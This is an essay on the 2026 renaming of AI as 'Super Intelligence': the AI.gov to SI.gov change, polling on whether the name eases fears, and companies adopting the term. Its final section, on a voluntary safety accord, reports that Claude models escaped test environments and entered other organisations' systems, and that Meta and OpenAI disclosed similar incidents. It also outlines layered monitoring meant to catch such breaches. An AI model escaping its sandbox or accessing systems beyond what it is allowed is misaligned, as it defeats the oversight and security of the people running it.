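The September order covers government websites, and the White House's own AI site had the old name in its address, AI.gov. The White House opened the site in March 2019, during Trump's first term. The Biden administration relaunched it in May 2021, and Trump's second administration relaunched it again in July 2025 to present its AI Action Plan. In October 2026 the White House opened a new site at SI.gov, and by the end of that month the old address led to the new site.

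Michael Kratsios announced both the first AI.gov and SI.gov, seven and a half years apart.

### The first AI.gov

On 11 February 2019, Trump signed an order that started the American AI Initiative. The order directed federal agencies to prioritize AI in their research spending, open more of their data and computing power to researchers, and help train workers. The administration launched AI.gov about five weeks later.

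Kratsios was then Trump's deputy assistant for technology policy. iHeart's *White House rolls out AI.gov* (2019) describes the site as a one-stop shop for federal work on AI, with fact sheets, strategy documents, and officials' speeches and testimony. The article, dated 24 March, puts the launch on 23 March, which can't be right because Engadget's *White House launches site to highlight AI initiatives* (2019) covered the site on 20 March.

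The site prominently featured the February order, but also older work. Engadget found the Obama administration's strategic plan for AI research there, along with AI Next, a programme at the Pentagon's research agency DARPA. Engadget also noted that AI.gov was an offshoot of the White House's website, not a separate government body. That has been true of every version run by Trump's White House, and the site changes so much with the president because no agency with its own staff and habits runs it.

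### The Biden version

Before Joe Biden took office, Congress gave the government more to put on such a site by passing the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act, which also contains the federal definition of AI. The act set up a national programme of research and coordination, created an office inside OSTP to run it, and required that office to do regular public outreach.

OSTP released its version of AI.gov on 5 May 2021. The White House's *The Biden Administration Launches AI.gov* (2021) presents the site as a way to connect the public with federal work on the "design, development, and responsible use of trustworthy artificial intelligence". The site held policy documents and strategies, examples of how people were using AI, and news from the agencies and advisory boards that took part in the initiative.

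Accounts that date AI.gov to the Biden years are describing this relaunch. The mistake is easy to make because the press release's title uses the word "launching", but its first sentence refers to "the new AI.gov", which implies there was an earlier site.

The site had mainly advertised a presidential order in 2019, but by 2021 it served a programme that Congress had created, and the word "trustworthy" had become more prominent. The Biden administration reworked the site again in October 2023, when Biden signed his own AI order, and used it to recruit AI specialists into government. It also posted agencies' lists of how they used AI, which covered more than 700 uses. Those lists were probably the most useful thing any version of AI.gov has held, because they let outsiders see what the government was doing with the technology.

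### A leaked draft and the AI Action Plan

In June 2025 reporters found the source code for a rather different AI.gov on a public code-sharing site. The General Services Administration (GSA), which buys software and other services for the government, had posted an early version there. According to the consultancy ML Strategies, this AI.gov was meant to "accelerate government innovation with AI", and the code gave an apparent launch date of 4 July. The GSA then took the code down.

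The leaked code was for tools that civil servants would use, including a chatbot and a way to connect agencies' software to commercial models. ML Strategies treats the leak as an accidental disclosure of parts of the AI Action Plan, which is a stretch because the plan is a policy document. In August 2025, the GSA opened a service much like the leaked one at USAi.gov.

The AI.gov that went live on 23 July 2025 had no such tools and instead showcased the Action Plan, which the White House published the same day. TheWrap's *Trump White House Launches AI Website, Shares Plan for ‘Global Dominance’* quotes the site's description of a "race to achieve global dominance in artificial intelligence". To win it, the administration would remove "red tape and onerous regulation", expand the electric grid and promote the ethical use of AI. It would also stop China and other adversaries from "free-riding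 on our innovation and investment".

Trump had ordered the plan in January 2025 and given his advisers 180 days to write it. Its three parts, on speeding up innovation, building infrastructure, and diplomacy and security, recommend more than 90 actions to federal agencies. Kratsios signed it, along with David Sacks, then Trump's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, and Marco Rubio, as national security adviser. In the copy on Chiang's personal website, they say its goals are for "near-term execution by the Federal government" and call the plan "our roadmap to victory".

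The newsletter America First News, which is partisan but quotes the page, reports that the site also advertised a Presidential AI Challenge to make students "confident participants in the AI-assisted workforce". Trump had created the challenge in an April 2025 order on AI education, which also set up a White House task force chaired by the OSTP director.

This version of AI.gov served both people who follow technology policy and parents of schoolchildren. When the administration moved to SI.gov, it continued to serve parents but did much less for people who follow policy.

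### How the name changed, day by day

AI.gov kept its old title, "President Trump's AI Strategy and Action Plan", for at least nine days after Trump signed the September order. Inside the Suits loaded the page on 2 October and counted 45 uses of "AI" and none of "Super Intelligence".

The Internet Archive, a nonprofit library that stores dated copies of web pages, has a copy from 8 October that still has the same title. That day, Trump posted that anyone who says "artificial intelligence" is "THE ENEMY", according to Raw Story's *Trump's rebrand escapade hits 'enemy' speedbump within the White House* (2026), which relays an Axios report that the White House itself was still using the old term.

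A copy of AI.gov stored on 13 October shows the site halfway through the change. The title of this page, the White House's *President Trump's SI Strategy and Action Plan*, differs from the old one by a single letter. The logo reads "SI GOV", although the address is still AI.gov, and the heading is now "Inaugurating the Era of Super Intelligence", from the title of the September order. But whoever made the changes missed several places:

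- Two of the links below the heading still read "AI Education" and "Presidential AI Challenge".
- The short description that search engines display still promises "youth education in artificial intelligence".
- A button labelled "Read the Executive Order" leads to the page for the Action Plan. Presumably the label used to name the plan, and someone changed the words without changing the link.

The two names together appear fewer than a dozen times in the readable text of that copy, whereas Inside the Suits had counted 45 uses of "AI" eleven days earlier. Unless the tracker's count included the page's hidden code, someone had probably cut text as well as swapped terms.

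SI.gov was already up by 13 October, the date of a survivingopy of its home page, the White House's *America's Super Intelligence Initiatives*. AI.gov did not yet lead to SI.gov, so the government had two home pages on the same subject, with different text.

The names of the image files help to narrow the dates. Both sites keep their images on the servers of Webflow, a commercial service for building websites, which gives each project and file a long identifier. Identifiers of this type normally begin with a time stamp, in the form of eight characters that stand for a number in base 16. The number is a count of the seconds since the start of 1970. SI.gov's project identifier begins with 6accf825, which works out as follows:

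6accf825 (base 16) = 1,791,817,765 seconds = 12 October 2026, 15:09 UTC

That was just after 11 in the morning in Washington on Columbus Day, a federal holiday. The identifier of SI.gov's link-preview image gives a time about 40 minutes later. By the same method, someone uploaded the "SI GOV" logo for AI.gov on 6 October. The White House seems to have relabelled AI.gov first and started a new site six days later. These time stamps record when someone created a file, which may not be when the public could first see it. Still, they fit the stored copies well, and they make 12 or 13 October the most likely date for SI.gov's first appearance.

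Kratsios announced the new address in a post on X in October. If the time stamps are right, the site did not exist before 12 October, so the post is probably no older than that. The White House publicised this launch less than that of Biden's version in 2021, which OSTP announced in a press release. The White House list of OSTP news for October 2026 includes items such as the national medals and an agreement with Finland, but nothing on SI.gov.

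Inside the Suits loaded AI.gov again and found that by 29 October its title was "SI.gov | America's Super Intelligence Initiatives" and "AI" no longer appeared anywhere. The switch therefore came between 13 and 29 October.

The White House's main site took longer to change. On 5 October its home page menu still had "Lead the World in AI", although a statement published on the site the day before used "super intelligence" and "SI" seven times and did not use "AI". By 29 October the menu read "Lead the World in SI" and linked to SI.gov. But a copy of the page from 4 December still lists "AI.Gov" among the key initiatives and has an entry called "SI.gov" at the bottom. Giella found that other federal sites had the same mixture of terms in early December.

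SI.gov is easy to confuse with America.gov, which Trump launched on 29 September, the same day as the order. People use America.gov to ask questions about government services and information, and its makers advertise it as turning "29,000 websites into one" (Scribner, 2026, *Everything to know about America.gov, Trump's new AI website*). America.gov uses AI, whereas SI.gov is a set of ordinary pages about AI policy.

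### How a .gov address works

Only government bodies in the United States can have a .gov address. Federal sites, including the Department of Commerce's *AI Safety Institute* page, carry a standard banner stating that a .gov site "belongs to an official government organization". The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) has run the .gov system since 2021, when it took over from the GSA. An agency that wants a new name applies to CISA with approval from its own head or chief information officer. CISA checks that the agency is eligible and then registers the name at no charge.

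The owner of the name then decides what it leads to. When someone types in AI.gov, the browser finds the server for that name and asks it for the page. The server can reply with a redirect, a short message giving a new address, which the browser then loads. Or the owner can have both names lead to the same pages, in which case the address bar still shows AI.gov. Either method would produce what Inside the Suits saw on 29 October, when AI.gov brought up a page with the new title.

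The White House has good reason to keep AI.gov registered. The address has been in use since 2019, and links to it in many news stories, school newsletters and footnotes would fail if the registration lapsed. Those links may no longer lead to the material originally cited, however. If a 2022 paper cites AI.gov for the Biden administration's research strategy, the link now leads to a page about winning the race for Super Intelligence. Readers who want the older material have to look for it in the Internet Archive or among the Biden White House pages that the National Archives preserves.

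### What changed on the page

The wording moved in two steps, first on AI.gov and then on SI.gov.

| | AI.gov before the change | AI.gov on 13 October 2026 | SI.gov on 13 October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Title | President Trump's AI Strategy and Action Plan | President Trump's SI Strategy and Action Plan | America's Super Intelligence Initiatives |
| Goal | "global dominance in artificial intelligence" | "global dominance in super intelligence" | To win a race for Super Intelligence |
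| Action Plan | The main content | In the title and behind a mislabelled button | Not on the home page |
| School competition | Presidential AI Challenge | Presidential AI Challenge | Presidential SI Challenge |

Much of the text on SI.gov is lightly edited from AI.gov. The relabelled AI.gov said that whoever "has" the largest SI ecosystem would set global standards and reap "broad economic and security benefits". SI.gov changes "has" to "builds" and "benefits" to "rewards". Both versions are based on the opening of the Action Plan, which made the same claim about AI but described the benefits as economic and military.

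The new version is a little less boastful. The home page no longer mentions "global dominance", and "our Nation will win", from the October version of AI.gov, has become "We intend to win it" on SI.gov. These edits are weak evidence of a change in policy, because Trump kept talking about winning and a copywriter who wanted shorter sentences would have made much the same changes.

A quotation has changed too. SI.gov quotes Trump as saying that "The United States of America is the Leader in SI". The relabelled AI.gov had a longer version, also attributed to Trump, which added that the administration planned to keep it that way. Vice President JD Vance said almost exactly this about AI at a summit in Paris in February 2025. Trump may have repeated the line later, but if the site is quoting the 2025 remark, it credits the wrong person and inserts a term that nobody in the administration was using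 yet. The September order doesn't tell officials to alter quotations.

The largest loss was the Action Plan, which was the reason for the 2025 relaunch but did not appear on the SI.gov home page. The White House may have left it out because a prominent link to "America's AI Action Plan" would have put "AI" on a page that otherwise avoided the term. Or it may simply have wanted to show newer things, since the plan was fifteen months old. The plan remained in force, but the home page no longer led readers to its list of what the government had said it would do, which was the most specific material on the old site.

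### Three executive orders out of at least eleven

SI.gov replaces the plan with a section on Trump's executive orders "on Super Intelligence" across both his terms. The stored copy shows 0 orders, which is almost certainly the starting value of a counter that rises as a visitor scrolls down the page. The actual number depends on which orders count, but it is at least eleven with the orders on data centres and education.

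The White House chose three of them to describe:

- The Genesis Mission, from 24 November 2025, is an effort to speed up scientific research with AI. The Department of Energy leads it, using the computers and data of its national laboratories. SI.gov calls it the country's "flagship SI-for-Science initiative" and says that it brings together 15 federal agencies. In July 2026 the White House had announced more than $5 billion for the same project under the heading "a National Mission on AI for Science", and OSTP's news page still lists that release under its old title.
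- The order on data centres, from 23 July 2025, is meant to speed up federal permits for the buildings that house AI computers.
- "The American SI Stack", also from 23 July 2025, is about exports. A stack in this sense is everything a customer needs to run AI, from chips and data centres to models and applications. The order itself refers to the "American AI Technology Stack".

In January, Kratsios (2026) gave a House committee a fuller account of the export programme, then called the American AI Export Program. Companies would offer the stack in modular packages, and one purpose was to help other countries develop their own AI capabilities. The government had not yet asked companies for proposals, and the formal launch was months away. SI.gov says in the present tense that America "exports its full technology stack" to allies and partners. It doesn't mention the aim of giving buyers some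 independence.

The section also briefly mentions "clearing barriers in January 2025" and "frontier security in 2026", which must mean the first AI order of Trump's second term and the one of June 2026. It leaves out two of the more disputed orders: the third order that Trump signed on 23 July 2025, which tells agencies not to buy chatbots with a political slant, and the December 2025 order against state AI laws. The September order, which gave the site its name, isn't among the three either. The White House evidently chose orders about building and selling things for the home page.

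If the count covers both terms, it must include the February 2019 order that led to the first AI.gov, so SI.gov has relabeled that order as one on Super Intelligence too. This goes further back than the renaming in the 29 September fact sheet.

### The education programme

SI.gov has the same three education initiatives as the relabelled AI.gov, almost unchanged. The task force on AI education, now called the "White House Task Force SI Education", is meant to bring "SI literacy" and training to schoolchildren and their teachers. The Presidential SI Challenge, with the First Lady, Melania Trump, is a national competition for students, educators and schools to become "SI ready". The Pledge to America's Youth lists companies and organisations that have promised resources for teaching the subject. The White House launched it in 2025 as "Pledge to America's Youth: Investing in AI Education", but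 both SI.gov and the relabelled AI.gov use only the short form, so the link did not need rewording. It still leads to an address that ends in "edai".

The April 2025 order behind the task force and the challenge keeps its original wording, so the "SI" task force's duties are set out in an order about artificial intelligence education. The new name also creates a practical difficulty for teachers, because their textbooks, their state's guidance and the software on their pupils' laptops mostly use "AI", and children who enter the challenge will have to learn that "SI" means the same thing.

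The 2025 site's closest reference to jobs was its promise that these programmes would prepare students for an "AI-assisted workforce". Kratsios recommended the new name as a comfort to people worried about their jobs and safety, but the SI.gov home page he sent them to covers almost nothing about either. It doesn't mention employment, and the only phrase that might refer to safety is "frontier security".

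## Would a new name ease fears about jobs and safety?

Kratsios's claim that the new name would ease fears about jobs and safety is easier to test than Trump's claim that the name is accurate, because it makes a prediction. If Kratsios is right, people who hear the software called "super intelligence" should worry less than people who hear the same software called "artificial intelligence".

The administration had a problem with public opinion. Lawler (2026) reports in *Trump and CEOs try to shed AI's toxic branding* that leaders in Washington and Silicon Valley feared a backlash against AI and data centres would slow the technology down. Lawler describes the new label as an attempt to evoke the technology's promise without "all that negative baggage". This is probably the best short account of how the name could calm people, though Lawler expected AI to seem just as scary under another name.

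### The argument in steps

Kratsios's conclusion needs four premises. The layout here is a reconstruction:

1. Many people fear what AI will do to jobs and safety.
2. Some of that fear comes from the name, or from the images it calls up, and not from what the technology does.
3. "Super intelligence" calls up more comfortable images.
4. Enough people will hear and accept the new name for this to matter.

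Even if Kratsios is right about every step, the effect could be too small to notice, because each step narrows the group of people a new name could reassure. Suppose, using invented figures, that 60% of adults are worried, one in ten of them worry only because of the old name, and half of those people adopt the new one. Even if the new name removed all their worry, the share of worried adults would fall by only 60 × 0.1 × 0.5 = 3 percentage points, which is about the margin of error of an ordinary poll of 1,000 people.

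### How worried Americans are

The premise that people fear AI is the easiest to support. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Bull, 2026) reports an AP-NORC poll from early October in which 64% of Americans said AI is developing "too fast". A day earlier, *Most U.S. Voters Want Stricter AI Rules* (International Business Times, 2026) reported a poll in which 84% of registered voters saw AI as a threat to American workers and majorities wanted tighter government oversight. Both polls came out within ten days of the September order, so they roughly describe the public Kratsios was addressing.

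People give milder answers when the questions are milder. YouGov (2026) asked 1,099 adult citizens between 31 March and 2 April how they felt about advances in AI, and let them choose as many words as they liked. 54% chose "cautious", 47% "concerned" and 38% "skeptical". People can be cautious about something without being afraid of it, so "cautious" shouldn't count as fear, though "concerned" probably should.

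Americans are more pessimistic about AI's effect on jobs nationally than about its effect on their own. Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a poll released on 30 March, found that seven in ten Americans thought AI would cut jobs. Generation Z, the youngest adults, were the most pessimistic. Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) also found that Americans expected job losses, but workers did not think their own jobs would disappear.

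In February and March 2026, the Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) at the University of Pennsylvania asked 1,330 people how worried they were that they could lose their job or have their hours reduced because of AI. 10% were very worried and 18% were somewhat worried. But 30% of the sample were not working, so about four in ten of those with a job were worried. The last column below is calculated from Annenberg's figures.

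| Group | Very or somewhat worried | Not too or not at all worried | Not working | Worried, as a share of those working |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 28% | 40% | 30% | 41% |
| Democrats | 37% | 36% | 27% | 51% |
| Independents | 30% | 44% | 26% | 41% |
| Republicans | 21% | 46% | 33% | 31% |

The gap between people's worry about their own jobs and their worry about other people's helps Kratsios a little. Someone who fears for their own job usually has a particular reason, such as a manager who has just bought software that does half of it. Someone who feels fairly secure but thinks other people will lose their jobs to AI relies more on general impressions from the news, which a new name might influence somewhat.

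### How much of the fear comes from the name

Americans have become more concerned about AI while its name has stayed the same, so the name can't explain the increase. The Pew Research Center has asked Americans for several years whether the growing use of AI in daily life makes them more excited than concerned, more concerned than excited, or equally both. In 2021, 37% were more concerned than excited. By June 2025, in a survey of 5,023 adults, 50% were more concerned and only 10% were more excited.

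Gallup's surveys with Bentley University (Gallup, 2026) found that attitudes to AI improved for two years and then cooled in 2026, most of all among young adults, even though the name stayed the same. Opinions also differed by task. The share of people who thought AI was better than humans at helping students with homework rose from 26% to 29%, while opinions of its hiring recommendations stayed about as poor as before. If the words "artificial intelligence" were the main cause of negative attitudes, they ought to lower opinions of AI across all tasks.

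The term "AI" could still add a constant amount of fear. Decades of films about murderous computers may have made people dread the term as much in 2021 as they do now. To detect that effect, researchers have to describe the same technology under different names, as several have done.

The closest experiment to Kratsios's claim is *"Look! It's a Computer Program! It's an Algorithm! It's AI!"*, which Markus Langer and colleagues presented in 2022. In two studies, with 397 and 622 participants, they described automated decision-making systems under different names, including "algorithm", "computer program" and "artificial intelligence". The name affected how complex participants thought the systems were, as well as evaluations such as how much they trusted them. These findings give Kratsios's claim some support, and the researchers noted that someone could use the effect strategically to influence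 opinion, which is more or less what he proposed.

But the participants judged short descriptions of unfamiliar systems, so they had little to go on besides the name. Most Americans have used AI themselves. In a February poll with The Economist, YouGov (2026) found that 63% had used it and 23% used it regularly. For someone who uses a chatbot regularly, that experience is better evidence about it than the name of its category. Langer's experiments also measured only immediate reactions, so they can't show whether an effect lasts for months while people read news about layoffs.

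The label "artificial intelligence" can also put shoppers off. In 2024 Mesut Cicek of Washington State University and colleagues published experiments with more than 1,000 American adults. In one, two groups read descriptions of a smart television that were identical except that one included the words "artificial intelligence". The group that saw those words was less willing to buy the television. The researchers traced the effect to lower emotional trust and found it was stronger for products people considered risky, such as medical devices.

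This supports the idea that the term "AI" has negative associations, but the experiment compared mentioning AI with leaving it out, and sellers benefited from leaving it out. The administration can't do that, since it wants the public to admire the technology and has built a website about it. A fairer test for Kratsios would describe a television as having "super intelligence" instead of "AI".

In two experiments with 4,976 American and British participants, published in 2024, Sacha Altay and Fabrizio Gilardi labelled some news headlines as AI-generated. Participants rated those headlines as less accurate and were less willing to share them, even when the headlines were true or a human had written them. The effect was a third as large as that of labelling a headline false. Altay and Gilardi found that it arose because people assumed AI had written the whole thing without human supervision.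 A different label would help if it changed that assumption, but "super intelligence" doesn't refer to human supervision.

Opinion polls often include a description of AI, which limits how much a new name could change the answers. Quinnipiac University (2026) described AI to its respondents as "technology that enables computers to complete tasks that humans typically do". That description would still suggest a threat to jobs if the poll called the technology "super intelligence".

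Renaming a medical scan probably did reassure people. Doctors originally called magnetic resonance imaging (MRI) "nuclear magnetic resonance" imaging because it picks up signals from the nuclei of atoms in a strong magnetic field. They dropped "nuclear" in the early 1980s. The usual explanation is that the word made patients think of bombs and radiation, although some radiologists also wanted to keep the scanners separate from the speciality of nuclear medicine. It is hard to know how much the new name calmed patients, because the scanners were changing too.

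The MRI case gives Kratsios little support because AI mostly doesn't resemble it. "Nuclear" suggested a specific danger that the machine did not have, since an MRI scan uses no X-rays or radioactive material, so dropping the word corrected a mistake. "Artificial" doesn't suggest that a machine will take someone's job or escape its makers' control. People got those ideas from employers, from the news and in some cases from the heads of AI companies. The doctors also removed an alarming word without replacing it, while Trump added a new one.

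### What "super" brings to mind

The main objection to Kratsios's argument is that "super intelligence" is a more alarming name than "AI". Tech Times UK's *Trump's 'Super Intelligence' Rebrand Creates A Bigger AI Problem* (2026) raised this objection the day after the UN speech. The term already had a technical meaning, and it refers to the kind of machine that people who worry about human extinction have in mind.

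Polls on superintelligence lend the objection some support. In a 2023 YouGov poll for the AI Policy Institute, a group that favours regulation, 63% of American voters said regulation should aim to actively prevent AI superintelligence, 16% disagreed and the rest didn't know. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against building superintelligence before anyone can control it, surveyed 2,000 American adults in the autumn of 2025. In that survey, 64% wanted developers either to wait until superhuman AI is provably safe and controllable or never to build it, while only 5% wanted them to press ahead as fast as possible. Given their aims, both groups may have chosen questions that raised these numbers, but even a large bias is unlikely to explain the whole gap between 64% and 5%.

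An older survey allows a cleaner comparison because it asked about both ordinary AI and a much stronger kind. In June 2018, Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe, then at Oxford, surveyed 2,000 American adults and found that 41% supported developing AI and 22% opposed it. For "high-level machine intelligence", which they explained as machines that could do almost all economically relevant work better than today's median worker, support fell to 31% and opposition rose to 27%. However, respondents were reacting to a described ability, not just a grander name.

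Kratsios's best reply is that most people may not know the technical meaning. In the Quinnipiac poll of March 2026, a slight majority of adults felt they knew "just some" (34%) or "hardly anything" (19%) about AI. The Future of Life Institute (2025) tested voters on whether AI could already do 16 things, and put 24% of them in its high-knowledge group, 61% in the middle and 15% at the bottom. People who are unsure what AI can do today are unlikely to have read Nick Bostrom on minds that far exceed our own. To them "super" may simply mean "very good", as in "super job", and the name could sound like a harmless compliment.

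This reply is fair, and it may well be true of many people in the first weeks, but it has two weaknesses. The first is that people can work out what "super intelligence" means without having read Bostrom. In ordinary English, the words mean an intelligence greater than the usual kind, which is human. A paralegal who fears that software will do the job better and cheaper could at least take "artificial" to mean a poor imitation, as in artificial vanilla, but "super" rules out that reading.

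The other weakness is that people keep learning the technical meaning from the news. In the week of Trump's December remark, Senator Bernie Sanders called on Congress to ban superintelligence. Giella also quotes a recent warning by Alexandr Wang, Meta's AI chief, that it is hard to imagine humanity keeping control of a superintelligence "1000x smarter and more capable than humans in every field". The government has given a voter who knows "Super Intelligence" from a school competition a reason to connect it with that warning. More knowledge doesn't seem to make people calmer, either. In the Future of Life Institute's survey, the high-knowledge group thought about AI's long-term effects more often than others, and half were very concerned.

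Litt (2026) argues in *Why Trump's Rebrand of Artificial Intelligence to Super Intelligent Matters* that the way people talk about AI already puts far too much emphasis on intelligence and far too little on artifice. If so, "artificial" was the more reassuring half of the old name, because it was a reminder that people make these systems and can redesign them or switch them off. The public may not hear it that way, but this reading is at least as plausible as the idea that "artificial" frightens people. Trump's own complaint was that the word made the technology sound fake, which is not a frightening quality.

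The White House had a more soothing message available. In its rationale for the new name, which Giella quotes, it argued that the most capable systems "increasingly amplify human ingenuity" and help Americans do things that used to be impossible. "Amplify" is a good word for worried workers because it implies that the systems still need people. A name built on that idea, such as "assisted intelligence", would have suited Kratsios's purpose much better than Trump's choice of "super intelligence", which attributes all the ability to the machine.

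### A name with a president attached

A new name can only reassure people who use it or at least aren't irritated by it. Lawler cites a YouGov poll from the week of the September order in which 53% of respondents considered "artificial intelligence" the better term and 9% preferred "super intelligence". The remaining 38% presumably chose neither or weren't sure.

That is a poor start for the new name, but the poll doesn't refute Kratsios. Pollsters asked which term was better, not which was more worrying. The new name was also about a week old, and people tend to prefer the words they know. The poll does show that few people felt any need for a change. If the old name had caused much distress, one might expect more than one person in eleven to welcome a new one.

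The bigger difficulty is that "Super Intelligence" is unmistakably Trump's phrase. Something similar happened with the Affordable Care Act, the 2010 health insurance law that nearly everyone called Obamacare. The president's name pushed people towards the opinion they already had of him. In September 2013, the broadcaster CNBC asked half of a poll's respondents about the law under one name and half under the other. Opposition was 37% for the Affordable Care Act and 46% for Obamacare. Support was also higher for Obamacare, at 29% against 22%, partly because fewer people said they didn't know what it was.

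If "SI" works the same way, it could make Trump's supporters more comfortable with the technology and his opponents less so. The Annenberg figures suggest that this would do Kratsios more harm than good, because Democrats were more worried about their jobs. Among people with jobs, about half of Democrats feared losing work to AI, compared with about three in ten Republicans.

A name can also affect one party and not the other. In an experiment published in 2011, Jonathon Schuldt, Sara Konrath and Norbert Schwarz asked 2,267 American adults whether the world's climate was changing, calling the phenomenon "global warming" in some versions of the question and "climate change" in others. Among Republicans, 44% thought global warming was real and 60% thought climate change was. Democrats gave nearly the same answer either way, at about 87%. The 16-point gap among Republicans is large, but part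 of it may reflect a sensible reading of the question, because the two phrases don't mean quite the same thing. A cold winter seems to count against warming but not against change.

The same design would test Kratsios's claim cheaply. A pollster would ask one random half of a sample how worried they are about "artificial intelligence" and the other half about "super intelligence", with the same description of the technology in both. If about half of each group is worried, the margin of error on the difference is roughly

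1.96 × √(0.25/n + 0.25/n)

where n is the number of people in each half. With 1,000 people in each, that is about 4.4 percentage points. An effect as large as the one on Republicans in the climate experiment would be obvious in the full sample, while the three-point effect in the invented example above would need a much bigger poll. Breaking the results down by party would matter as much as the total, because a drop among Republicans and a rise among Democrats could cancel out and look like no effect at all.

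### Fear of a word and fear of a layoff

In March 2026, before the renaming, Axios pressed Kratsios about voters' worries over jobs, child safety and the way the technology was reshaping daily life (*Kratsios says Trump AI push won't raise power bills*, 2026). He repeatedly brought up Trump's policy on protecting people from higher electricity bills. That didn't answer the questions about jobs or children, though a policy that keeps bills from rising would ease a household's fear of higher bills.

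The administration had also just sent Congress its recommendations on AI, which Kratsios described as being in the "early innings". According to Axios, the four-page framework left long-running disputes about protecting children unresolved. So by October, AI had a new name, but there was still no settled policy to address some of the public's fears.

A new name may reassure people who dislike AI because the term reminds them of robots in films. It will not reassure someone whose employer has replaced half the department with software, because those jobs are still gone. Nor will it reassure a parent worried about what a chatbot tells a teenager, or the staff of a hospital that has lost its records to an AI-assisted attack. These people want to know what will happen next and who is responsible for it.

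An exchange on 13 November shows how little the new name does to ease this kind of worry. A telecommunications failure had grounded flights across the country, and a reporter asked the Homeland Security secretary, Markwayne Mullin, whether an AI-related error might be the cause. Hendrix quotes him as replying, "We call it 'SI' around here, remember." Mullin then added that nobody could rule anything out yet, so a stranded traveller would have learned only a new name for the possible cause. Hendrix thought the correction was almost a joke, and some people online took it badly.

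A more defensible version of Kratsios's argument is that people's fear of a hazard often doesn't match its danger. The psychologist Paul Slovic showed in the 1980s that people judge a hazard largely by how much dread it inspires and how unfamiliar it seems. He also showed that experts, who pay more attention to expected deaths, often rank the same hazards quite differently, and nuclear power was the standard example. If Americans dread AI more than the evidence warrants, a calmer name might bring their fear closer to the actual risk, and they might benefit from tools they would otherwise avoid.

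That argument depends on knowing that the fear is excessive, and nobody has estimates of deaths or job losses from AI that are reliable enough to show this. The people who build the systems disagree about it too. The argument also supports correcting people's beliefs, which requires information about what AI does and doesn't do. A name that reduced fear without informing people would reduce justified fear just as much. People might then be slower to learn new skills or support safety rules they would otherwise have wanted.

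The SI.gov home page has little information of that kind. The White House uses the page to promise to win a race, which is more likely to worry than reassure people who think AI is already developing too fast, nearly two-thirds of the country in the AP-NORC poll.

### Kratsios's reason and Trump's

Trump and Kratsios wanted the new name for different reasons. On 29 September, after the summit at the White House, Trump said that "artificial" made the technology sound like a hoax and that super intelligence was "the exact opposite". He thought the old name made people take AI too lightly, while Kratsios thought a new one would help people who already took it very seriously. The problem, as Lawler saw, is that most Americans already agree with Trump that AI is no hoax and are worried for that reason.

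The two reasons can both hold, because a thing can seem more powerful and less threatening at the same time if people believe it is on their side, as they might with a superhero or their own country's navy. Trump's talk of American leadership suggested that AI would be on Americans' side. But that comfort comes from trusting whoever controls the thing. A new name doesn't create that trust, and people who lack it have more to fear when the thing seems more powerful.

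Trump came close to admitting this on 4 December 2026, when he said it might sometimes be "too super". "It" could mean the word or the technology. If he meant the word, he was conceding that the name is sometimes an exaggeration. He more likely meant the technology, since "we have to be a little bit careful" fits a technology better than a word. In that case, he used the new name to express the fear that his science adviser expected it to ease.

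## Companies that took up the name

Executives who switched to "Super Intelligence" had no legal duty to do so, because the September order does not bind companies. The earliest uses with a firm date are from 29 September, the day of the order and a week after the UN speech. The heads of Nvidia, Dell, SpaceX, Salesforce and Microsoft had all used the new name in public before SI.gov went up, probably on 12 or 13 October, so the website can't have prompted them.

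| Date in 2026 | Company | Use of the new name |
|---|---|---|
| 29 September | Nvidia | Jensen Huang, on a panel at the White House |
| 30 September | Dell Technologies | Michael Dell, heading of a product post |
| 2 October | Tesla and SpaceX | Elon Musk, post on X |
| 4 October | SpaceX | Musk's promise to rename SpaceXAI |
| 9 October | Salesforce | Marc Benioff, post of the "SIforce" logo |
| By 11 October | Microsoft | Satya Nadella, blog post |
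| 14 October | Nvidia | Huang, interview with Bloomberg |
| 21 October | Tesla | Musk, earnings call |
| 21 October | Meta | Mark Zuckerberg, earnings call |
| By 30 October | Tesla | Third-quarter filing |
| By 31 October | SpaceX | Third-quarter report |
| By 31 October | Microsoft | Letter to shareholders |

### Slips and corrections on 29 September

Huang, whose company makes most of the chips that AI runs on, was the most enthusiastic early adopter of the term. Lawler reports that Huang used it twice in a post and repeatedly during the White House panel. When he said "AI" by mistake, he told the audience, "I am going to get good at this." He had also started calling data centres "super intelligence factories". Musk, who runs Tesla and SpaceX, also corrected himself to "SI", but some of the other executives who appeared with Trump that day kept saying "AI".

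No company would discuss the name on the record. Some representatives of AI companies told Lawler anonymously that their firms generally supported the change and planned to say "SI" when they met the president or worked with the federal government. Others didn't expect the name to catch on outside those settings. One compared it to the Gulf of America, a name that many oil executives had adopted inside their companies as well as in public.

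### The White House Accord on Super Intelligence

Six companies signed a document with the new name in its title that day. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, lists the signatories as Sundar Pichai of Google, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Musk for his AI company xAI, and Huang. Brockman is OpenAI's president; its chief executive, Sam Altman, was giving a keynote speech at the company's developer conference. Microsoft and Amazon were not among the six.

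The accord is a voluntary promise about safety. It says that companies training and deploying frontier models should set up four layers of checks:

- controls inside the company that monitor what a model can do and whether it behaves as intended, during training and after release, with attention to cyber, biological and chemical risks;
- an internal team that checks whether those controls work and whether the company fixes the problems they reveal;
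- an independent outside auditor or evaluator that tests the controls again;
- an independent committee of the board of directors that receives reports from everyone above and makes sure the fixes happen.

Companies should also make sure that their models do not hack into systems or access them in unintended ways. Mascellino connects this to incidents that three of the signatories had disclosed. Anthropic had reported four cases in which its Claude models escaped test environments and entered other organisations' systems, and Meta and OpenAI had reported incidents of their own.

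Suppose a model breaks into a real company's server during a test. Under the accord, the monitoring should catch it. If it doesn't, the internal team should find out why, the outside auditor should check that the repaired monitor works, and the board committee should hear about all of it from people who don't report to the engineers responsible. Banks organise their risk controls in much the same way. The arrangement is sensible, but its effectiveness depends on how much the auditor can see and what happens when a company ignores a bad report.

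The accord creates no new regulatory requirements. Trump told reporters that it was "morally binding" and that AI firms should police themselves. The signatories agreed to meet regularly to set standards, and acknowledged in the text that it may eventually make sense to turn the measures into law. The Federal Trade Commission can act against firms that deceive consumers about their own practices, so it might pursue a company that signed and then did nothing, but a page of general commitments would make that case hard to build.

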